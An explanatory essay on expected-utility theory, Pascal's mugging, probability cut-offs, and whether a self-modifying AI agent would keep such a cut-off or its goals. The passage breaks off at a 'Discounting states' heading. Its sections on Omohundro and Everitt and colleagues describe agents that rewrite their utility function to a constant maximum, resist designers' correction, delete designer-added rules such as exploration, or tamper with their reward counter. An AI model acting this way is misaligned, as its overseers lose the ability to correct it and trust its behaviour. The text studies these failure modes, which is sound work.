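# Goal stability under self-modification and the treatment of improbable outcomes in expected-utility agents

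## Expected utility, self-modification and very small probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. On the standard account, the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

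In standard expected utility theory, if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a tiny chance of an enormously good one can outweigh everything else the agent cares about. This problem is well known, and one remedy, nearly three centuries old, is to ignore probabilities that are small enough. A much newer question is whether an agent that can rewrite its own program would keep this rule.

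### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent's preferences under risk follow the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers come from the agent's own choices between gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A traveler likes Cardiff better than Bangkok, and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. That order leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer her Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is then

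1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

and since she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 as well. Longer lotteries work the same way: multiply the utility of each prize by its probability, and add up the results.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Every utility u has become 4u + 1, but the traveler's preferences haven't changed. In general, all the utilities can be multiplied by any positive number and increased or decreased by any constant, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Calling an outcome "worth a million" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the unit, and there is no set way to convert one agent's units into another's. After a change of scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff,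 and a utility function with no highest value still has none.

Stretching utilities unevenly can change which gamble an agent prefers, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 has one of 2.5, so the agent prefers the first gamble. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but increases the second gamble's expected utility to 5, so the agent now prefers the second.

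Why should preferences follow an average at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. They asked for four things:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
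- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. They proved that these preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also proved that this function is unique apart from its scale and zero point. The agent's preferences can be about anything as long as they satisfy the axioms, and the agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities.

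Each axiom has critics. Continuity implies that the agent would accept some small enough risk of death for the sake of $10, which many people reject when they hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which slightly raises their risk of death. The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a person draws one of 100 tickets. Option one pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 34 chances of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence forbids the switch, because the change affected only tickets on which the two options paid the same. Many people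 find the axiom compelling in the abstract but still see nothing irrational in switching.

### Pascal's mugging

Tiny probabilities cause trouble even for an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for huge numbers. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

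Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, was considering a reasoner that assigns a lower probability to hypotheses that take a longer computer program to describe. Adding an arrow to 3^^^^3 makes the stranger's story only slightly longer, so its probability drops only slightly, while the number of lives at stake grows enormously. The chance that refusing would save 3^^^^3 people cancels the chance that it would kill them only if the two are exactly equal. Otherwise, the remaining difference, however tiny, will decide what the reasoner does.

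The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. (The historical Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward makes faith a good bet.) Ordinary promises don't persuade Pascal. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, but he thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100. So the mugger claims magical powers. Pascal allows one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal also values happy days of life at a constant rate, with no upper limit, and his wallet is worth one such day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore make the trade even, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion.

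*Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell, 2022) is a sequel in which Pascal tells a friend what happened. His wallet is worth 1 unit, while a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of getting 10¹⁸ units is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 units, so he hands over the wallet and is pleased with the bargain.

Pascal is vulnerable because his utility function has no upper bound, even though every quantity involved is finite. For any price c and any probability p above zero, a payoff larger than c/p makes the trade worth taking, and an unbounded utility function always allows for an outcome that good. The muggers in Russell's story exploit this by asking for the probability first and naming the payoff afterwards. Changing units won't help Pascal, since doubling all his utilities just makes the comparison 200 against 2. Assigning lower probabilities to larger promises would help, but only if the probability falls at least as fast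 as the utility rises, for every promise the mugger could make. An upper bound on utility would also help. If no outcome could be better than Pascal's present situation by more than a million wallets, then no chance below one in a million could be worth a wallet to him.

Russell finds that Pascal mostly cannot protect himself by distrusting his own estimates. Suppose half of tomorrow's muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal's guess about which kind he has met is no better than a coin toss. Then he should plan around a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever he will guess. Now suppose a mugger offers a payoff that looks worth 1.5 units by Pascal's estimate on the spot. If that estimate is the higher figure, the offer is really worth about 0.75 units and Pascal should plan to refuse. If it is the lower figure, the mugger has to promise ten thousand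 times as many days to make the offer look equally good, and by the corrected probability it is worth over 7,500 units. So Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more likely to be honest and pay the one who seems less likely. With a more realistic spread of errors, he would reduce an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, which is enough to resist a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. The correction is always finite, so a large enough promise can outweigh it.

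### Two old remedies

The same difficulty arose in mathematics long before Pascal's mugging. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a puzzle about a game of chance, which Gabriel Cramer later simplified into what is now called the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible prize adds half a ducat to the expected payoff (1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4, and so on), so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet Cramer observed in 1728 that no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

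Cramer suggested, among other things, that any sum above about 16 million ducats would please him no more than 16 million, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. In modern terms this is bounded utility, meaning that the utility function has fixed upper and lower limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the standard axioms already force utility to be bounded, but this follows only if the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many prizes, such as the complete coin game. The continuity axiom does rule out options of infinite utility, but outcomes can each have a finite utility with no upper limit, just as every whole number is finite and there is no largest one. An agent that ranks only lotteries with finitely many prizes can therefore satisfy all four axioms and have unbounded utility. Such an agent can still face a mugging, because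 a mugging needs only two possible outcomes.

In letters of 1728 and 1732, which Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* quotes in translation, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed leaving the prizes unchanged and counting small enough probabilities as zero. If we ignore every outcome less likely than 1/32, the coin game is worth 2.5 ducats. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed general cut-offs. He treated chances below 1 in 10,000 as negligible because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's risk of dying within the day, and healthy men of that age did not worry about it. For questions of money, he thought a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 was enough.

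Nicolaus Bernoulli himself admitted that he could not say where the threshold should be, since it would be odd to count a chance of 1/99 in full and a chance of 1/100 not at all. D'Alembert favored 1/128 for the coin game, while Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, told Buffon that 1 in 100,000 would be safer than 1 in 10,000. Buffon's argument from the 56-year-old also shows only which chances people do ignore, and has to assume that their everyday attitude to risk is rational to conclude that they should ignore them.

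A probability cut-off has the advantage of being easier to specify than a limit on utility. Utilities have no natural unit, so a rule such as "ignore any payoff above a million" is meaningless until someone fixes the scale. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, so the cut-off can be a single number that is easy to write into a program and just as easy to change.

### An agent that can edit its own threshold

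Most people faced with Yudkowsky's stranger would keep their five dollars, whatever their theory of rational choice implied. Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial agent whose program consists of the expected-utility calculation, with no separate common sense to overrule the answer. If its designers want it to ignore the stranger, they have to build that in, and an obvious way is to have it disregard probabilities below a cut-off. It is harder to say whether the agent would keep the cut-off if it could modify itself.

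An agent self-modifies when it changes its own program, goals or decision rule, or when it builds a new agent to take over. The successor is the later version of the agent or the new agent it built. Russell's Pascal comes close to self-modification when he binds himself today to a plan for tomorrow's muggers, but he does not change how he reasons. An agent with access to its own program can go further and choose how its successor will make decisions when it meets the mugger.

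A property is reflectively stable if an agent that has it and could remove it would choose to keep it. Suppose a chess program's goal is to win as many games as possible, but a fault makes it resign every hundredth game. The program would remove the fault if it could, so the fault is not reflectively stable. The goal probably is, because a modified version without it would win fewer games. A bad goal can be as reflectively stable as a good one.

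An agent with an unbounded utility function could ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000, Buffon's threshold for money, and otherwise calculate expected utility as usual. (Rules of this kind have several exact forms.) This agent would refuse Pascal's mugger. It would also refuse to give up 1 unit of utility for a 1-in-2,000 chance of 10,000 units, because that probability is below its threshold. Yet this second offer involves nothing magical, and its expected utility is 5 units, a net gain of 4.

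The threshold is a number in the agent's program, and the agent can edit it. If it changes 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, its successor will accept offers like this one. If the agent judges the edit by its utility function alone, it should make the change, because the prize is already worth 10,000 units to it and nothing in that function favors one threshold over another. Under the rule it now follows, however, it should leave the number where it is, since the edit brings a near-certain loss of 1 unit and a benefit too unlikely to count. The chess program's reason for keeping its goal does not obviously apply here, because the threshold is not part of what the agent wants. The edit also governs every later decision, and over a long enough run of such offers, the chance that at least one pays off is no longer small. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires knowing which standard it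 applies to the edit, and whether it considers one offer or everything its successor is likely to face.

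## Why an expected-utility agent keeps its utility function

An agent that judges every change to itself by its current utility function has a strong reason to keep that function. That reason does not apply to every other part of its program, and it may not apply to a threshold.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He explained his reasoning in a short talk that March, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

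Omohundro considers any system, whatever its internal design, that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. Those changes affect everything it does from then on, so it has a strong reason to make improvements such as a faster algorithm. But even a small change to its goal could have terrible lasting results by the standard of its current goal. The system therefore has reason to study itself carefully and work out exactly what its goal is before it edits anything. Later versions will make their own edits, which will serve the current goal only if those versions know what it was.

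Omohundro expects self-modification to produce an agent with a utility function and argues that, in the limit, the agent will behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors in a market put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect its own program can look for every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix.

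Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent did so, it would spend the future destroying what it now values. It considers the suggestion while it still loves books, so it has good reason to refuse.

None of this protects a threshold below which the agent ignores probabilities, because the threshold is not part of the utility function. A self-improving agent looks for irrationalities to remove, so if ignoring small probabilities is irrational, it should remove the threshold. Forbidding the agent to change the threshold might not help either. Omohundro considered giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, but thought the system would treat the revulsion as another obstacle to work around. It could build another agent to do the calculations it cannot do itself, or add a layer of software on top of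 its code and edit only that layer.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because the agent stores its utility function in the physical world. An agent might have the odd goal of maximizing the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, which it would best achieve by overwriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let its opponent see the change. Taking revenge would reduce utility under its old function, but the agent never has to do it if the threat deters the opponent. In all three cases, the agent changes its utility function because doing so has higher expected utility under the current one.

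An expected-utility agent protects its utility function only when doing so raises expected utility. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard objects to terms such as "drive", because the agent has only a utility function, a model of its environment, and actions that it chooses to maximize utility. The word "drive" may suggest that it also has a separate urge to protect its goal.

### A model of self-modification

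In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's informal argument mathematically and found that it works for only one of three ways an agent might evaluate the future.

In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. The agent's policy gives an action for every possible history, and its beliefs give a probability for each percept, depending on the history and the latest action. Its utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

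utility at step 1 + γ × utility at step 2 + γ² × utility at step 3 + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. With γ = 0.9, utility ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as utility now.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent modify itself in two ways. In the policy-modification model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will pick its next action. The agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing the policy it already has. Ordinary learning does not count as modification. A chess program that changes its openings after a run of losses is still following the same policy, because that policy already specifies what to do after such losses.

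The agent's options cannot include every policy, because a policy assigns an option to each possible history, so there are always more policies than options. The agent instead chooses among policies that have names, such as those that some computer program can carry out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a name for an optimal policy can always be added.

In the utility-modification model, the agent chooses a utility function for the next step instead of a policy, and its successor acts optimally by that function. This is no more restrictive than choosing a policy, because any policy is optimal for some utility function. The agent can make its successor follow a particular policy by giving it a function that equals 1 when the successor's latest action fits the policy and 0 otherwise.

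The main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility at each step is the latest reward. The designers hope that it will use its intelligence to find good chess moves. But a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1.

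### Three ways to evaluate a rewrite

For an agent that cannot modify itself, the value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus the value of continuing from there, discounted by γ. Self-modification makes this definition ambiguous in two ways. The agent might evaluate the future with its current utility function or its future one, and it might expect its current policy or its successor's to choose later actions.

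Let h′ be the history after the next percept, and let E stand for the average over the percepts the agent might receive, weighted by their probabilities. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions:

- Hedonistic: value = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ × V(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: value = E[uₜ(h′) + γ × V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: value = E[uₜ(h′) + γ × V(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

Here uₜ and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, and uₜ₊₁ and πₜ₊₁ are the ones it chooses for the next step. V is the value of continuing from h′ under the given policy, calculated in the same way. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents use uₜ throughout.

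Suppose, for illustration, that the chess agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step when it plays properly and 0.1 per step when it doesn't try. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility per step adds up to ten times that utility, so proper play is worth 6 and not trying is worth 1. Suppose also that the agent can make its usual move and change its utility function in the same step. The successor would have no reason to play well, so by the original function the rewrite is worth 0.6 for the first step plus 0.9 × 1 for the rest, or 1.5 in total.

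| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves from | Value of no rewrite | Value of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its successor's policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent prefers the rewrite. Theorem 14 generalizes this result by showing that switching to a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation. No step can be worth more than 1, and every step after the switch is worth exactly 1, so the total is as high as possible. This holds even if the agent foresees that its successor will play terrible chess, because it scores that chess at 1 per step. In the worst case, the successor cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score,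 and people might struggle to stop it.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself (Theorem 15). It assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it does to itself, so a rewrite makes no difference to its predictions. Designers who think of an agent as separate from its environment will typically build one like this. It has no motive to damage itself or to avoid damage. A Mars rover that reasoned this way could drive into a rock and wreck its computer, because it predicted that it would carry on as before.

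The realistic agent refuses the rewrite because it expects its successor to lose chess games, and it judges those losses by its current utility function. This is Omohundro's reasoning. By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal under its initial utility function, then every action it actually takes is as good under that function as the one its initial policy would have chosen, however often it changes its policy.

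The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after one particular percept. The successor does worse than the original policy after that percept and no better after any other. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so the successor has lower expected utility than the original policy, if only slightly, and an agent that acts optimally does not choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

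This proof does not apply to an agent that ignores outcomes below a probability threshold. A possible successor might be identical to the agent except that it gives up 5 units of utility after a percept with a probability of one in a million. An expected-utility agent rejects this successor because its expected utility is 0.000005 units lower. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 rates the two equally and might switch. A threshold can therefore make an agent's goal less stable in situations it considers very improbable.

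Hibbard proved in 2012 that, under certain assumptions, agents will not choose to modify themselves. According to Everitt and colleagues, his result establishes only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Other policies that do modify it may be equally good, and Hibbard excluded those by assuming that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. His result holds even for ignorant agents, which have an optimal policy of leaving themselves alone but may have an equally good policy of wrecking themselves. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

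### What the theorem assumes

Total utility in this model can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because each step is worth at most 1 and later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. If the agent gave the mugger the same 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise that Pascal did, even the best possible promise would be worth only 100 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴ units.

A γ very close to 1 raises the limit enough to make some very improbable offers worth taking, but the limit stays finite. Everitt and colleagues' agents therefore don't need a threshold, at least to defend against promises that grow without bound.

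The theorem starts from an optimal policy, which may not exist if utility has no limit. Suppose an agent that does not discount the future can collect a prize on any day it chooses, and the prize grows by 1 unit every day. Whatever day the agent plans to collect it, waiting one more day would be better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no plan is best. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy always exists in their model, where bounded and discounted utility rules out such cases.

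An agent with unbounded utility can still compare two successors if each has finite expected utility. It will then prefer a successor that shares its utility function, for the same reason the realistic chess agent does. But Theorem 16 does not cover agents with unbounded utility, which include all those most vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither beliefs nor utilities depend on modifications. The agent's actions in the world affect what it observes next, but changes to its own program do not, and its utility function places no value on being modified or unmodified. This excludes all three of Omohundro's exceptions. For example, the agent cannot scare off an opponent by giving itself a desire for revenge, because nobody in the model reacts to changes in its program. Designers could make the utility function penalize self-modification to try to prevent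 harmful rewrites, but Theorem 16 makes this unnecessary, and the penalty might also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real agent may have to learn the effects of its modifications and may be unable to predict a successor more capable than itself. In one respect they make the agent's task harder than it would be in practice, because they let it make almost any modification at any time, but it still makes only harmless ones.

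### Rules that the agent may remove

A realistic agent may change its own program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite will improve its expected utility. Theorem 16 allows such changes. It even allows the agent to replace its utility function, as long as the new one leads to equally good actions by the old one's standard. For instance, the agent could give its successor a utility function that rewards doing whatever the original policy would have done. The successor may also have bad plans for situations it will never reach.

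Goal preservation therefore protects behavior that is optimal by the first utility function, but not a rule that makes the agent's behavior worse by that standard. Everitt and colleagues give the example of exploration. An agent that always takes the action it considers best may never discover that its model of the world is wrong, so designers sometimes make it try actions at random. Suppose the best action is worth 0.9 by the agent's own estimate, including anything it expects to learn, and a random one is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent acts at random on a tenth of its steps, it expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 per step. A successor without the rule can expect 0.9, so the agent may remove the rule, even if its designers were right to include it. The agent estimates the loss from exploring using the same beliefs that exploration might have corrected.

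Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that learn what to value. If designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent may judge those changes by its initial function and modify itself to stop learning. If that initial function is wrong, the agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it.

An agent that resists correction may also fail to do what its designers had in mind, because they may have chosen the wrong utility function. The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might change the chess program to give high rewards for lost games, since its utility function counts rewards rather than wins. Omohundro makes the same point about a chess robot that keeps a running total of its victories. If its goal is to make that total as big as possible, it can increase the number without playing.

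Like the exploration rule, a threshold sometimes makes the agent give up expected utility, as when the agent turns down a 1-in-2,000 chance of 10,000 units. If the agent compares successors by expected utility, it has the same reason to delete both.

The exploration rule makes the agent act at random now and then but does not change how it compares successors, whereas a threshold may also affect that comparison. If it does, the agent is not maximizing expected utility when it decides whether to delete the threshold, and Theorem 16 does not establish what it will do.

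### The timing objection

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) criticizes the goal-preservation part of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. The usual example is staying in existence, and another is keeping one's goals. People who worry about superintelligent AI often rely on the thesis because it lets them predict some of what such a system would do without knowing its final goal.

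Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal but fails to take a means that the goal requires. Southan and colleagues argue that merely abandoning the goal is not such a violation.

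When an agent deletes one of its goals, it is hard to find a time at which it has a goal and is failing to achieve it. Suppose Omohundro's book-loving agent deletes its love of books on Monday and lets a library burn down on Tuesday. On Monday, before the deletion, the agent has the goal, but the library is still standing. When the library burns on Tuesday, saving it would not serve any goal the agent has.

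One reply is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday, when it decides to stop loving books. It still loves them at that point and can foresee the fire, so it is rejecting a means of saving the library. A defender of the objection could answer that means-rationality only forbids an agent from failing at goals it still has when the failure occurs. But a traveler who wants to be in Rome on Friday clearly acts against her goal if she throws away her only ticket on Monday. On the defender's view, this would stop being irrational if she also arranged to lose interest in Rome by Thursday.

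A realistic expected-utility agent uses its current utility function to score everything that happens later, including what happens after it has stopped using that function. Suppose the agent values a library on Monday. It will then give a low score to a future in which the library burns down on Tuesday, whatever it will want by then. The agent scores deleting its goal by the consequences, as it does any other action.

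Someone could build an agent that stops counting successes and failures as soon as it drops its goal. Whether it kept the goal would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose there are ten libraries, and the agent will save nine from fire if it keeps its goal and none if it drops it. If each library saved is worth 1 and each one lost is worth 0, keeping the goal is worth 9 and dropping it is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every score makes a saved library worth 0 and a lost one worth −1. Keeping the goal is then worth −1, but dropping it is still worth 0 because the agent has stopped counting, so the agent prefers to drop it. A realistic agent would count all ten libraries either way, so the subtraction would lower both totals by 10 and leave its choice unchanged.

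The timing objection is more convincing against the broad claim that any agent with a goal must try to keep it. Having a goal, in the everyday sense, doesn't require caring what happens after the goal is gone. Someone who plans to learn the piano and then loses interest has not obviously made a mistake. Hedonistic agents also show that an agent can have a utility function at every step and still give it up. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's argument works only if the agent can anticipate the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. His prediction about almost every sufficiently powerful AI system depends on both conditions.

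Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports a weaker general claim. Gallow used decision theory to examine what an instrumentally rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were random. Such an agent would be biased toward keeping those desires, in line with a conjecture of Bostrom's, and toward choices that leave less to chance. The bias toward keeping desires makes goal preservation more likely but not rationally required.

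*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a different objection, this one to the related argument that agents will try to preserve themselves. An agent may have several final goals with different weights, and surviving may help with one but hinder others, so the agent won't necessarily try to survive just because survival serves one of its goals. Much the same is true of keeping any single goal. An agent that cares about both books and peace might agree to stop caring about books if that would prevent a war. It would judge the bargain by a utility function that already weighs books against peace, so the argument that an agent judges changes by its whole utility function still stands.

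## Rules that ignore improbable outcomes

The strength of an agent's reason to delete its probability threshold depends on how its program handles outcomes below that threshold. The instruction "treat it as zero" is too vague to implement because it doesn't specify whether the outcome's probability, its utility, or its whole term in the expected-utility sum becomes zero.

### Three kinds of zero

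Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and a gamble pays 10 units of utility with probability 0.9995. Otherwise, 1 time in 2,000, a disaster costs 100,000 units. The gamble's expected utility is

0.9995 × 10 + 0.0005 × (−100,000) = 9.995 − 50 = −40.005

so an expected-utility agent refuses it if refusing is worth 0. A programmer who wants the agent to ignore the disaster could write any of these instructions:

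- Set the disaster's probability to zero and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. The gain of 10 becomes certain, and the gamble is worth 10.
- Set the disaster's utility to zero and leave its probability alone. The gamble is worth 0.9995 × 10 + 0.0005 × 0 = 9.995.
- Drop the disaster's term from the sum and change nothing else. The gamble is worth 0.9995 × 10 = 9.995.

Setting the disaster's utility to zero and dropping its term always give the same total, because any probability times zero is zero. The first leaves a complete gamble with a harmless event in place of the disaster, while the second leaves probabilities that sum to only 0.9995. In this example the agent accepts the gamble under all three instructions, and the difference of 0.005 looks like a rounding error.

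The difference matters when the other outcomes are bad. Suppose the agent must choose between losing 10 units for certain and a gamble that loses 10 units with probability 0.9995 and 100,000 units otherwise.

| Calculation | Certain loss of 10 | Loss of 10 with a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −10 | −59.995 |
| Rescale the probabilities | −10 | −10 |
| Zero the disaster's utility | −10 | −9.995 |
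| Drop the disaster's term | −10 | −9.995 |

An agent that rescales is indifferent between the two options. An agent that zeroes the utility or drops the term prefers the option with the disaster, because a score of zero is better than that of any other available outcome. It would prefer a gamble with more possible disasters even more strongly. If 1,000 different disasters each had a 1 in 2,000 chance, they would have a combined probability of one half, and the gamble would be worth −5.

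The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so this preference is arbitrary too. If 20 is added to every utility, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 9.995, so the agent's choice reverses. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 avoids this, because adding 20 to every utility then adds 20 to the value of every option, and the two options still tie.

In her doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) therefore rescales in the simplest rules she considers. Rescaling has its own problems. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) points out that an agent that gives a state of the world probability zero will not take any bet on that state. If the agent ignores the chance of an earthquake, it won't pay a penny for a ticket that pays a million if one happens, even if it has no other stake in earthquakes.

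### Naive discounting and the division problem

Kosonen calls the simplest rule naive discounting. For each option, the agent ignores every outcome less likely than a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and calculates the expected utility. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The result of naive discounting depends on how the agent lists the possible outcomes. Suppose a warehouse owner can earn 5 units by storing fireworks for a year, with a 1 in 500 chance of a fire that leaves her 10,000 units worse off. The deal has an expected utility of 0.998 × 5 − 0.002 × 10,000 = −15.01. Naive discounting gives the same figure because 1 in 500 is above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so she refuses.

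Now suppose she notices that the fire is equally likely to start in any of four rooms. If she lists four fires instead of one, each has a chance of 1 in 2,000. She deletes all four, values the deal at 5 and takes it, although the building is as dangerous as before.

Any risk can be ignored in this way. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post on another part of Kosonen's work, gives the example of human extinction. Extinction by an asteroid on January 4, 2055, is improbable enough to ignore, while extinction by a pandemic this century may not be.

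As a natural repair, Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The four fires then count as one outcome if they are equally bad. But if they cost 10,000, 10,001, 10,002 and 10,003 units, the owner prefers the less costly ones, so they count as four outcomes and the deal is again worth 5.

An agent that ignores every outcome below a probability threshold would sometimes ignore all of them. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number and pays that many dollars. If the largest number is 9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely results and the average payoff is $4,998.50. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is below the threshold.

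Rescaling also fails when every outcome falls below the threshold. It uses the standard formula for conditional probability, which divides by the probability of the remaining outcomes. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* notes that this formula is undefined when that probability is zero. The agent could lower its threshold until some outcomes remain, but this doesn't help with a perfectly sharp dart, which has probability zero of hitting any particular point on the board. Pruss instead proposes trimming the best and worst ends of the range of utilities.

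### The cost in dominance

Naive discounting also conflicts with statewise dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and better in some possible case. A free ticket with a 1 in 2,000 chance of $1,000,000 dominates having no ticket, but an agent that uses naive discounting values both at zero and is indifferent between them.

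An easy fix, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting, is to break ties by ordinary expected utility. The agent now takes the free ticket, but it can still violate dominance when the two options don't tie. Kosonen's example sets the threshold at 3 in 100 to keep the numbers simple. A machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100, and utility equals money. Option A pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Option B is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on number 50.

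B pays more than A on number 50 and the same on every other number. Under both options, the chance of $100 is below the threshold, so the agent deletes the $100 outcome. A is then worth 0.50/0.99 × 10 ≈ 5.05, and B is worth 0.49/0.98 × 10 = 5. The agent prefers A because raising the prize on number 50 from $10 to $100 makes the agent ignore that number.

### Discounting states

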